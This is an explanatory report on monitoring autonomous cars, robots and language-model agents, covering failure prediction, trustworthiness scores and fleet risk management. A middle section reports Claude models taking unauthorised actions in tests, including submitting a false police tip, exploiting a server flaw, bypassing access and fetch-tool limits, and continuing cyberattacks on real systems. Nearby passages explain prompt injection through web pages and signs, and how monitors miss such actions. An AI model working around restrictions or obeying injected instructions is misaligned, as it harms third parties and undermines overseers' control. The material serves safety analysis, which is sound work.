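A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so it needs an automatic response that leaves it somewhere safe. The usual response is to stop at the side of the road, but doing so made an accident worse in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, and stopped with her pinned underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

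In its recall report to NHTSA the following month, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had therefore commanded the car to move out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the collision for Cruise, found that the woman's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras until the final stop. The system detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them as part of a person.

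The car had correctly detected a collision, and pulling over is reasonable after a light knock on the door, because it clears the lane. The mistake was to choose a response that was safe only if the car had correctly identified what it had hit, when staying still would have been safe regardless. The car had already stopped, so waiting for a remote operator to look at the camera pictures would have done little more than block the lane. Cruise changed the software and said that the new version would have kept the car where it was.

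Staying still can be dangerous in some places. A car that stops on a railway crossing has to move, and one that stops in the fast lane of a foggy motorway may be hit by drivers who cannot see it. The CARLA tests of Synergistic Simplex could not reveal this danger, because the road had no other traffic and each run ended once the car had stopped. Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback that suits the place and circumstances, and the system has to keep checking for danger while the car carries it out. For example, engineers could require the car to stay still after a collision until a person or an independent sensor has confirmed that nobody is underneath, unless staying there would be more dangerous, as it would be on a railway crossing.

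## What changes when the model is a language-model agent or a general-purpose robot controller?

A runway detector has one task, and each picture has one right answer. Many newer autonomous systems instead use models that take instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into robot movements. A language-model agent turns a written request into software actions, such as opening a web page, running a command or filling in a form. Each request the agent makes to other software is called a tool call.

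These models have no single correct output for a monitor to estimate. A robot can lift a cup by its handle or its rim and pass an obstacle on either side, so a movement unlike the training examples may still be good. A person's instruction also leaves out much of what they want, such as how hard to grip the cup. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that the same command can have different physical consequences in different situations. Closing the gripper with a given force may be harmless to a sponge but break an egg, so a monitor can't judge the command without knowing what the robot is holding. Likewise, when a software agent deletes a folder, the action may be routine or disastrous depending on what is in it.

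Errors can also build up over a long task. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, collected 3,180 runs of robot tasks with about 289,000 steps, an average of about 91 steps per run. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of ruining the task, only 40 per cent of 91-step runs would succeed. For 95 per cent to succeed, the chance per step would have to fall to about one in 1,770. Real robots do better than this simple model suggests because they can recover from many mistakes, for example by picking up a dropped cup. Other mistakes stay hidden for a long time, because a robot that has picked up the wrong cup may carry it to the shelf without any further error.

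### What a monitor can observe instead

| Signal | Robot controller | Software agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on the task | The cup gets closer to the shelf | More of a program's tests pass | Progress by unacceptable means |
| Repeated replanning | A third attempt at the same grasp | The same failed command with small changes | Confident mistakes |
| Spread among sampled actions | Proposed movements point in different directions | Proposed next steps differ | Errors common to all the samples |
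| Internal features | Values unlike those from successful runs | The same | Failures that look ordinary inside the model |
| Actions and permissions | Speed, force, working area | Tool calls, sites contacted, passwords used | Harmful use of a permitted action |

To measure spread, the monitor has the model propose an action several times from the same situation, with some randomness each time. A large spread may mean that the model has no good plan, or that there are two good plans. For example, if half the proposed paths pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the spread is large even though every path is safe.

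Software agents are easier to monitor than robots in one respect, because a tool call passes through ordinary software before it takes effect. A monitor can hold the call back, check it against written permissions and refuse it. Delaying a web form by a second for this check is acceptable, but a robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre in that time.

### Predicting robot failures

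*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals that need no examples of failure. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the controller's internal features from those of its training data. The second is the disagreement between overlapping plans, since these controllers plan in "chunks" of several movements at a time. If a controller plans ten movements, carries out five and then plans ten more, the last five movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first five of the new one. The monitor measures how far they differ and adjusts the result for the robot's speed, because a two-centimetre difference matters more during a slow, precise movement than during a fast one.

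This check takes little extra computation because the controller has already produced both plans, while measuring spread requires extra samples. But a controller that heads steadily for the wrong object also produces consistent plans, so the check can miss it. Redirected robots were similarly harder for the backdoor monitor TMT to detect.

Podolinsky and colleagues trained their monitor, VLA-TuG, on failures as well as successes. They used two VLAs, 228 tasks in simulation and eight on real robots. The monitor works as follows:

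1. At each step, it averages the controller's internal values separately for the scene camera, the wrist camera and the instruction.
2. A small network with a memory combines these values with those of earlier steps.
3. The network outputs a failure score and a probability for each of ten kinds of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress.
4. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold.

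The researchers suspected that many earlier monitors had learned to recognise failures that had already happened, because their training data included steps after the failure. For example, after a robot drops a cup, its camera shows the cup on the floor, and a monitor trained on those images learns to recognise the dropped cup. Training only on the steps before the failure improved early detection by up to 30 per cent over the best alternative learned monitor, at the same false-alarm rate.

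The alarm threshold comes with a guarantee about both kinds of mistake:

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the monitor flags, and the early detection rate is the share of failing runs that it flags in time. Developers choose α, β and the permitted risk δ that the guarantee is wrong. The four earlier detectors that Podolinsky and colleagues compare in detail had a guarantee only for false alarms, which a monitor can satisfy by never raising an alarm.

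Certifying that a monitor detects failures early requires failed runs to test it on. Suppose the required detection rate β is 90 per cent and the accepted risk of wrongly certifying a monitor, δ, is 5 per cent. A monitor that detects only 90 per cent of failures would catch all of n failures with probability 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent when n reaches 29. Developers therefore need at least 29 failed runs, even if the monitor catches every one. Collecting them is easy in simulation but expensive if each failure can damage a real robot.

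Both targets held in every experimental run that produced a certified threshold, compared with 57 to 71 per cent of runs for the alternatives. On tasks not used in training or calibration, the false-alarm target held in only 40 to 86 per cent of certified runs, though the alternatives did far worse, at 0 to 21 per cent. The guarantee often fails on new tasks because, as in conformal prediction, it assumes that new cases resemble those used for calibration. This is a serious limitation for a general-purpose robot, whose main attraction is that it can attempt new tasks.

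"Early" also has a weak meaning here, because an alarm counts if it comes at any time up to the failure, which human annotators marked as the moment when the robot made an obvious mistake or stopped making useful progress. An alarm just as the cup leaves the gripper therefore scores the same as one five seconds before. Cheng, Briand and Xie, by contrast, reported how many seconds ahead their driving monitor gave its warnings, which lets an engineer compare that time with the braking time.

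The base-rate problem applies here too. With α at 10 per cent and β at 90 per cent, at least 69 per cent of flagged runs would be real failures if the robot failed once in five runs. If it failed once in a hundred, the guaranteed share would drop to 8 per cent. So the monitor is most useful for a controller that still fails fairly often, and engineers may need to raise the threshold as the controller improves.

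After an alarm, knowing the kind of failure could help the robot correct itself. VLA-TuG's top three guesses included the true kind up to 44 per cent more often than always guessing the most common kinds would have. These guesses can narrow the choice of correction, but each may call for a different movement. As with cars, stopping is not always a safe fallback. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching something.

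### Steps nobody authorised

The failures above are failures to complete a task. An agent can also complete its task, or try to, by doing something nobody authorised. A progress monitor does not help with this threat, because the unauthorised step may be what moves the task forward.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported four groups of such cases from its own tests and internal use of its Claude language models (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

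The best-documented case began on 18 July, in a test that had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model submitted a false tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

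A monitor that only compared each action with that list could easily have let the tip through. This is the missing specification problem again, because nobody can list every harmful thing an agent might do on a random website. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of prohibited ones. If the agent may only read pages, a monitor can block every form submission without judging its content, although the test then covers fewer useful tasks.

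The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considers the real-world effects of all the cases minimal, which seems fair for a tip that no investigator followed up. But Anthropic's monitoring did not stop the tip, so that outcome depended on the police website.

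In July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and this review uncovered most of the cases. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, says the review first covered cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs with possible internet access. He adds that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often Claude behaves this way.

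Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". It is changing its training to make this less likely. It switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such actions. According to Rijo, the new tools blocked every case in the report. That is a sensible minimum test, but it is weak evidence that the tools will catch new cases, because developers can build a monitor around cases they already know.

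### Blocking an action before it happens

Reviewing transcripts afterwards suits rare problems whose consequences develop slowly. It is too late to stop an agent from submitting a form, and reviewers who read only a sample can easily miss any single incident. If they read a random 2 per cent of transcripts, and nine transcripts contain an unauthorised action, they have about a 17 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the nine.

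Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had ended. The company made changes after Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The main safeguard in those tests was a test environment that was supposed to have no internet connection, but it had one by mistake.

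For its internal cybersecurity tests, Anthropic then added a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping is usually less dangerous for a software agent than for a robot holding a heavy load, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a mess. Submitting an ordinary form on a site the agent is allowed to visit would not obviously trigger this classifier, so monitors also need to check actions against the limits of the particular task.

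Anthropic now asks outside testers to include those limits in every prompt and give them to the monitor. It recommends stating them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). In the July incidents, that claim was false, and Anthropic thinks it may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real.

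An agent may take harmful actions even when it has correct information about its situation. Anthropic altered one transcript so that it contained stronger signs of a real environment, and Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack anyway, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the same model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the model was asked to break into a simulated network and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The test does show that written limits need to be backed by a mechanism that can block an action.

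### Instructions hidden in pages and scenes

An agent may also take an unauthorised step because an outsider asked it to. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, so it may follow instructions that someone has placed in the page as though they came from the user. Security specialists call this prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page might contain instructions for AI agents to send the user's travel documents to an outside address. A robot that can read has a similar weakness, because someone can put instructions on a sign or label within view of its camera.

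As with a doctored road sign, checking the weights or encrypting the internal network is no defence. Filtering out all instructions would not work either, because agents often need to follow instructions they find, such as the steps in an installation guide.

The most useful evidence is a mismatch between the user's request and the agent's next action, such as sending travel documents to someone when the user only asked it to compare hotels. A monitor can look for such mismatches, and ordinary permissions can limit the damage when it misses one. An agent with no access to the documents cannot send them, whatever the page contains. Developers can also require the user to confirm payments, outgoing messages and deletions, though users who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them. For a robot, limits on speed, force and working area apply regardless of what is written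 on the sign.

### A second AI model as the monitor

Written rules can check which website an agent contacts, but judging whether an action fits an open-ended request usually requires understanding language. Developers therefore often use a second language model as the monitor. It can read the request, the task's limits and the proposed action, and catch problems that no rule anticipated, such as a program giving a witness statement about events it did not observe.

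A monitor's errors may be correlated with the agent's, as with two runway detectors trained on similar pictures. A monitor from the same family of models may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way as the agent. If the developers tell both models that the environment is a simulation, both may excuse an attack on a real server. A monitor that reads the whole web page may be misled by the same hidden instructions that misled the agent, while one that sees only the request and the proposed action has less context for judging whether the action is reasonable.

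Evidence that comes from neither model is therefore valuable. A network log can show that an agent has reached the public internet, regardless of what either model was told about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial AI-driven search that selected roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts, including one that contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering records for an outside reviewer.

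It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is reassuring, but the search would miss any incident that the first stage did not select. For example, if the first stage selects 95 per cent of incidents and the second identifies 90 per cent of those, the search finds about 86 per cent of all incidents.

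The two stages also help developers control cost. Running a second model of the same size on every step could roughly double the computing bill, while a cheap first check leaves the expensive model with a small fraction of the work. Human review remains a bottleneck. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, someone would have had 9,200 false alarms to read. In a related task, checking the environments in which Anthropic trains its models, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

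A second large model will often be too slow and too expensive to monitor a robot in motion. VLA-TuG takes less than a millisecond per step because it reuses values that the controller has already computed. However, this means the monitor is not independent of the controller, since all its information about the scene comes from the controller's internal representation. A slower model could still check the plan before the robot starts to move, with the fast monitor and limits on speed and force protecting people during the movement.

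## Can the measurements be combined into one trustworthiness score?

Monitors on a landing aircraft can produce dozens of measurements a second, and the system has to act on all of them together. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues propose combining them into a trustworthiness score, a single number for how trustworthy the AI model is at that moment. The score combines indicators of security, dependability, integrity and reliability, based on sensor data and measurements of the model. When the system detects or predicts an outlier, it adapts its behaviour. It can also use the score to alert users, or developers, who may then update the model.

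The proposal contains no formula or experiment. It leaves open how to put a failed weight check and a rising error rate on the same scale, how much each should count, and what qualifies as an outlier. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that the score's reliability still has to be ensured and that different uses may need different versions. They do not appear to have published a test of the score since, but other researchers have built related ones.

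### The control loop

The score serves a control loop called MAPE-K, short for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. According to *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), IBM introduced the loop in 2005. It divides a system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which observes the work and changes how the managed part does it. The four steps share a store of knowledge, which *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) describes as typically a set of models of the running system. On the landing aircraft, the loop might work like this:

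1. **Monitor:** collect the corner mismatch, the satellite position and the result of the latest weight check.
2. **Analyse:** calculate the score and compare it with a threshold.
3. **Plan:** choose a response, such as continuing on other instruments.
4. **Execute:** stop the autopilot from using the camera position.

The shared knowledge would include the runway's dimensions, the thresholds and a list of the instruments that still work.

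A low score can start the planning step, but the planner needs the separate measurements to choose a response. The same score of 0.6 might call for reloading the model, switching sensors or going around.

The loop also takes time. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) runs it inside a small robot's control cycle because a separate managing program would be too slow on the robot's cheap processor. This makes the design less modular, so the manager is much harder to develop and verify on its own.

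### Averages, minimums and caps

Suppose the indicators for dependability, integrity and reliability are all 0.95, but security is at 0.30 because a check for doctored images keeps raising alarms. The average is about 0.79, so a system that acts only when the score falls below 0.75 would not respond.

Changing the weights solves only part of this problem. If the failed attribute has weight w, the score is 0.95 − 0.65w, which falls below 0.75 only when w is greater than 0.31. The four weights must add up to 1, so they cannot all be that large, and at least one attribute can always drop to 0.30 without triggering an alarm.

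Writing about software that reads invoices and bank statements, Lonkar (2026) argues in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that any weighted average can rank a system that fails on something critical above a sounder one. In the example, a system scoring 0.78 on every attribute would rank below the one with the security problem. Lonkar recommends setting a separate limit for each critical kind of error and requiring the system to meet it even at the pessimistic end of the measurement's uncertainty.

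Taking the minimum of the four indicators gives 0.30 and exposes the failure. However, one noisy indicator can set off an alarm, and the result is the same whether one attribute has failed or all four have. Using the minimum also treats 0.30 for security as equally bad as 0.30 for reliability. Engineers can avoid this by setting a different threshold for each attribute, but then they no longer need the combined score to trigger an action.

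*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, combines the two approaches. It calculates a weighted sum of ten scores on a scale of 0 to 100, but caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or lower. Under this rule, the aircraft's security score of 30 would not trigger the cap, so its total would stay at 79. A security score of 29.9 would reduce the total to 30. The cap is an improvement on a plain average, but the framework's default weights have not yet been calibrated against real outcomes.

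### Probabilities

The indicators could instead be probabilities, each giving the chance that its attribute holds for the whole landing. If the four attributes were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.95³ × 0.30, or 0.26. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from 0.15, if no two attributes fail together, to 0.30, if the other three fail only when security does.

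This result has a clear meaning, which an average lacks. But the indicators have to be real probabilities, so that an attribute rated 0.95 holds in 95 per cent of such landings. Engineers also need to know how the failures are related. *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications* (2024) likewise concludes that designers of a trustworthiness measure must account for correlations between its parts.

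### Keeping uncertainty separate

An indicator of 0.95 based on 20 pictures deserves less confidence than one based on 2,000. Subjective logic, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence, keeps this difference visible by dividing an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate them from n observations, of which r are good and s are bad:

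b = r/(n + W), d = s/(n + W), u = W/(n + W).

W is usually 2. The uncertainty is then 0.09 with 19 good pictures and one bad one, and 0.001 with 1,900 good and 100 bad.

An opinion can be reduced to a single probability, b + au, where a is the probability assumed before any evidence arrives. But if a is 0.5, the result is 0.5 both when there is no evidence and when the model has failed on 500 of 1,000 pictures. Someone who sees only the 0.5 can't tell whether they need more data or a better model.

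Herd and colleagues use these opinions to update a safety case for a detector of traffic cones. In tests, the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. If the method just added later observations to that total, ten misses in a row would lower the estimated success rate only from 95.6 to 95.2 per cent. So after adding the new evidence, it moves some belief directly into disbelief whenever the detector breaks a limit, here by missing at least half the cones in a frame. In simulation, belief dropped promptly after such violations and recovered slowly.

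That is a sensible way to make an alarm respond quickly, but the resulting belief no longer estimates how often the detector is right. The monitor also counted missed cones using the simulator's correct answers, which a car on the road would not have.

### For and against a single number

The best argument for a score is that people can use it quickly. *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications* cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, whose single number lets administrators quickly assess a software flaw. The operator of a thousand driverless cars could inspect those with the lowest scores first. A misleading score would then cause some wasted inspections or delay a necessary one, but it would not directly control a car.

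Scores with a narrow purpose can also work well. In *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023) check each detection of a person for a face, hands and legs inside the bounding box. This raised the share of accepted detections that were right by about 20 per cent on average, compared with relying on the model's confidence. The gain was about 40 per cent at low confidence thresholds and disappeared at high ones.

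Ghobrial and colleagues do not think one number can describe overall trustworthiness, and suggest a radar chart with an axis for each aspect. The chart keeps the values separate, but the area of its shape is a poor summary because it depends on the order of the axes. With two attributes at 0.95 and two at 0.30, the area is 37 per cent larger when the weak attributes are next to each other than when they are opposite.

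The four attributes also overlap, so a score can count the same problem more than once. In the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, dependability has five components and security has three. The table shows what happens if an engineer gives the four attributes equal weight and divides dependability and security equally among their components.

| Property | Direct weight | Through dependability | Through security | Total |
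|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 25% | 5% | 8.3% | 38.3% |
| Reliability | 25% | 5% | – | 30% |
| Availability | – | 5% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Confidentiality | – | – | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Safety | – | 5% | – | 5% |
| Maintainability | – | 5% | – | 5% |

Integrity counts for more than seven times as much as safety, although nobody chose that ratio. Correcting the weights means deciding what matters, and people will disagree. Máté and colleagues illustrate this disagreement with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owners mostly want clean floors and private camera data, while certifiers need evidence of electrical safety, so the researchers set levels for each characteristic separately.

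More seriously, the score's scale is not tied to harm. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 does not correspond to a specific number of accidents, and a score of 0.8 might be acceptable in an empty car park but not outside a school.

A high score can also be falsely reassuring. *Towards a Policy-as-a-Service Framework* (Morris, Siegel and Kelly, 2020) warns that indirect measures of trust, such as driver interventions per mile, draw attention to what is measurable and can hide unforeseen risks. Tesla's visibility monitor often gave no timely warning when conditions impaired the car's cameras, so a score based on that monitor would have stayed high when drivers needed a warning.

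### Estimating the risk of the present situation

Engineers can avoid the missing scale by estimating the rate of accidents directly. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, do this with a bow-tie diagram, which traces how a threat can lead to an accident and which barriers might stop it. In their example, the threat is a pedestrian or vehicle in the car's path. The neural network that drives the car is the first barrier, and radar-based emergency braking is the second. For one threat,

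collision rate = threat rate × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂),

where P₁ and P₂ are the chances that each barrier works in the present conditions. These depend on the weather, known faults and the outputs of the monitors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets two such threats an hour. In clear weather, the network handles 99 per cent of them and emergency braking stops 90 per cent of the rest, so the collision rate is 2 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.002 an hour. In heavy rain with a blurred camera, the network handles only 80 per cent and braking stops only 70 per cent of the rest, so the rate rises to 0.12 an hour. The risk is 60 times higher, but the average of the two success rates falls only from 0.945 to 0.75.

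Hartsell and colleagues tested the method on 608 simulated drives in CARLA. Its changing risk estimates fitted the observed collisions clearly better than a constant rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, even though they had calculated the constant from those same drives. The method overestimated the risk when its estimate was above one collision a minute, a rate far higher than on any normal road. The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors supplying its inputs lengthened each processing cycle from 0.02 to 0.22 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 6 metres in the added time.

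The risk estimate depends on a complete list of threats and accurate success rates for the barriers. Hartsell and colleagues needed 300 simulated scenes to measure one barrier, and they note that collisions in a well-developed system would be too rare to find by random sampling. They also assume that the barriers fail independently under given conditions. Those conditions can include a known shared cause, such as rain, but an unlisted one would make the estimate too low.

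Two of the researchers who proposed the trustworthiness score worked at the Fraunhofer IESE institute in Germany, where another group also estimates risk. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) keeps the MAPE-K loop, but its analysis step assesses the risk of the current situation and what the system can still do safely. A car with a weakened camera might continue slowly on an empty road but stop before a busy crossing. This gives the planner much more information than a score would, although the design is still largely a vision with some parts built.

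### Does showing a score help people?

Nobody appears to have tested the proposed four-attribute score on users. The closest experiment is *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), in which 15 people saw a live trustworthiness score while they used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. Hidden operators sometimes planted flaws in the answers and lowered the score. The researchers estimated each person's trust mainly from whether the person accepted the answers, and gave less weight to the person's own ratings.

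In 16 of 25 cases, the person's estimated trust did not change after the score fell. It also stayed the same on 21 of the 26 occasions when the person seemed to trust the chatbot too much and was shown only a standard warning to check the output. The study was small and had no comparison group without a score, so it cannot establish what effect the display had.

The study by Ding and colleagues shows how a badly founded score can mislead. The chatbot's trustworthiness score started at 0.925, its result on a general knowledge test that had little to do with the tasks. Every participant's trust therefore started below the score, and in that situation the system's standard message was that people could rely on the chatbot. Ding and colleagues conclude that such a system should base its decisions on the underlying evidence instead of on the difference between two scores.

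Research on showing people a model's confidence in individual answers has had mixed results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study in which doctors' diagnoses were more accurate when the AI's advice came with confidence scores. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested a driverless vehicle that showed pedestrians how confident it was that it had detected them. People trusted the vehicle more when the number was high, and some reasonably questioned what it would do when they saw a figure such as 20 per cent. This result concerns trust and does not show that pedestrians made safer decisions.

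*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people more selective about the advice they accepted. But their decisions didn't improve, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Similarly, a low score for the runway detector would be little help to a pilot who can't see the runway through fog either. A message to ignore the camera and use the radio landing signal would direct the pilot to better information.

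## How does monitoring feed into risk management?

An alarm during a landing requires a decision about that approach. After fifty similar alarms at the same airport, the airline also needs to consider whether to keep using the runway detector there. That is part of risk management, which means estimating how likely and how severe harm is, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and changing the system or its use if it isn't. Before release, developers have to base their estimates on tests and predictions. Monitoring lets them replace some of the predictions with a record of what happened.

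The most detailed public examples come from driverless taxis, because US companies have to file a report with NHTSA when they recall a vehicle or its software. The cases below involve Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

### Seconds, days and months

Martínez-Fernández and colleagues propose running the MAPE-K loop in parallel with a development cycle. Each system uses the MAPE-K loop to adapt its own behaviour, while engineers use data from operation to improve the model and redeploy it. Monitoring data helps to manage risk in both processes.

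The proposal does not clearly provide for a third kind of decision, in which the operator restricts a whole fleet while engineers find out what went wrong. This decision matters because new models take time to deploy. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues cite a survey by the software company SAS in which organisations needed more than three months to put a finished model into use.

| Time available | Who decides | Usual evidence | Usual action |
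|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | The vehicle | One alarm | A fallback, such as slowing down |
| Days | The fleet operator | A few similar events | Restrict places, hours, weather or speed, or ground the fleet |
| Months | Developers and safety managers | Event rates, recordings, new tests | Collect data, retrain or redesign, revise the safety case |

While a vehicle carries out its fallback, it also has to save the evidence that the slower loops need. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, asks for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it. It also asks exactly which software version was running, whether a remote helper was involved, and whether the vehicle was operating in a degraded state. A record of the alarm alone would not contain any of this information.

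Over the next few days, reviewers first triage events, or sort them by urgency. They consider how badly each event could have ended and whether other vehicles would do the same thing. Because cars in a fleet share their software, an error by one suggests that the others could make it too, which is much less true of human drivers.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows the second and third loops applied to a fault that let cars drive at speed into freeway construction zones.

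| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee began a series of reviews, and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes |
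| 19 May | The committee restricted freeway driving again, until engineers had found and addressed the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo began to update the software |
| 25 June | Freeway service began to resume |
| 29 June | All 3,871 driverless vehicles had the new software |

The committee met within a day of the May events, long before anyone had a fix. It could meet that early because restricting the operational design domain requires much less knowledge than fixing the software. To set the restriction, engineers only had to know that the danger was on freeways, not why the cars misjudged the cones.

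The April measures evidently did not cover the whole problem. They focused on awareness of closures, while in May the cars either failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Lifting a restriction once one known cause is gone can therefore be premature. In May, Waymo set a stricter condition, requiring engineers to identify the causes first.

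An operator can also keep a restriction in place while it develops a repair. After Waymo's software let cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA records that every affected vehicle had these interim changes by 20 April 2026, while Waymo was still developing the full remedy.

Over months, developers can label the recordings, add them to the training and test data, and retrain the model or change the rules around it. They must then repeat the safety tests and revise the safety case. Releasing the new version to a few vehicles first limits the damage if it has a fault, but it only reveals faults that occur often. If 100 cars each drive 300 kilometres a day for a week, they cover 210,000 kilometres, and a fault that occurs once in a million kilometres would have about an 81 per cent chance of not appearing.

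### Safety performance indicators

An operator can collect hundreds of measurements across a fleet, but most have no agreed meaning for safety. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence no longer supports the claim, and someone has to respond. The triggers that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derived for their object detector are SPIs.

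Suppose a driverless taxi's safety case claims that the car stays behind a stopped school bus until the bus retracts its stop arm, the sign that swings out from its side while children get on or off. The natural indicator is the number of early departures per 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus. A rate per mile would hide the problem, since even a car that passed every stopped bus it met would have a low rate if it drove for days between encounters.

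Indicators can test claims about people and procedures as well. The table gives invented examples for the same taxi.

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The car stays behind a bus until the stop arm is in | Early departures per 1,000 encounters |
| Remote helpers recognise active bus signals | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions about buses |
| A software update removed a known fault | Repeats of the fault by cars with the new version |
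| The company finds nearly all violations itself | Share of violations on bus cameras that it had already found |

All of these indicators can be measured before a collision happens. Collisions with children are so rare that a fleet could have a serious fault for years before the collision rate revealed it, whereas early departures come from the same fault and are much more common. However, nobody knows exactly how many early departures correspond to one injury, so the threshold depends partly on judgement.

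A threshold may be crossed only because it was too tight or because the measurement included harmless cases. Engineers can then correct the indicator, but they should have to justify the change in the safety case. If an operator simply raises the threshold after each breach, the indicator can never show that the claim is false.

### Changing the risk estimate

The simplest useful result is what engineers can conclude when nothing has happened. The earlier calculation for failure-free flying hours also works for distance. If events occur independently at a constant rate λ per kilometre, and none has occurred in n kilometres, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is

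λ ≤ 3/n.

After two million kilometres without an event, the upper limit on the event rate is 1.5 per million kilometres. The true rate could be far lower, but the data are consistent with any rate up to that limit.

The limit loosens if events do occur. With one event in n kilometres it is 4.74/n, and with six it is 11.84/n.

These formulas use no earlier knowledge, although developers usually have some from simulation, test tracks or a similar vehicle. Bayesian statistics combines an earlier estimate, called the prior, with the new data. For rates, the calculation can be as simple as adding imaginary experience to real experience:

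new estimate = (a + k)/(b + n).

Here k is the number of events in n kilometres of driving. The prior is equivalent to observing a events in b kilometres, so a/b is the earlier estimate and b is the weight engineers give it.

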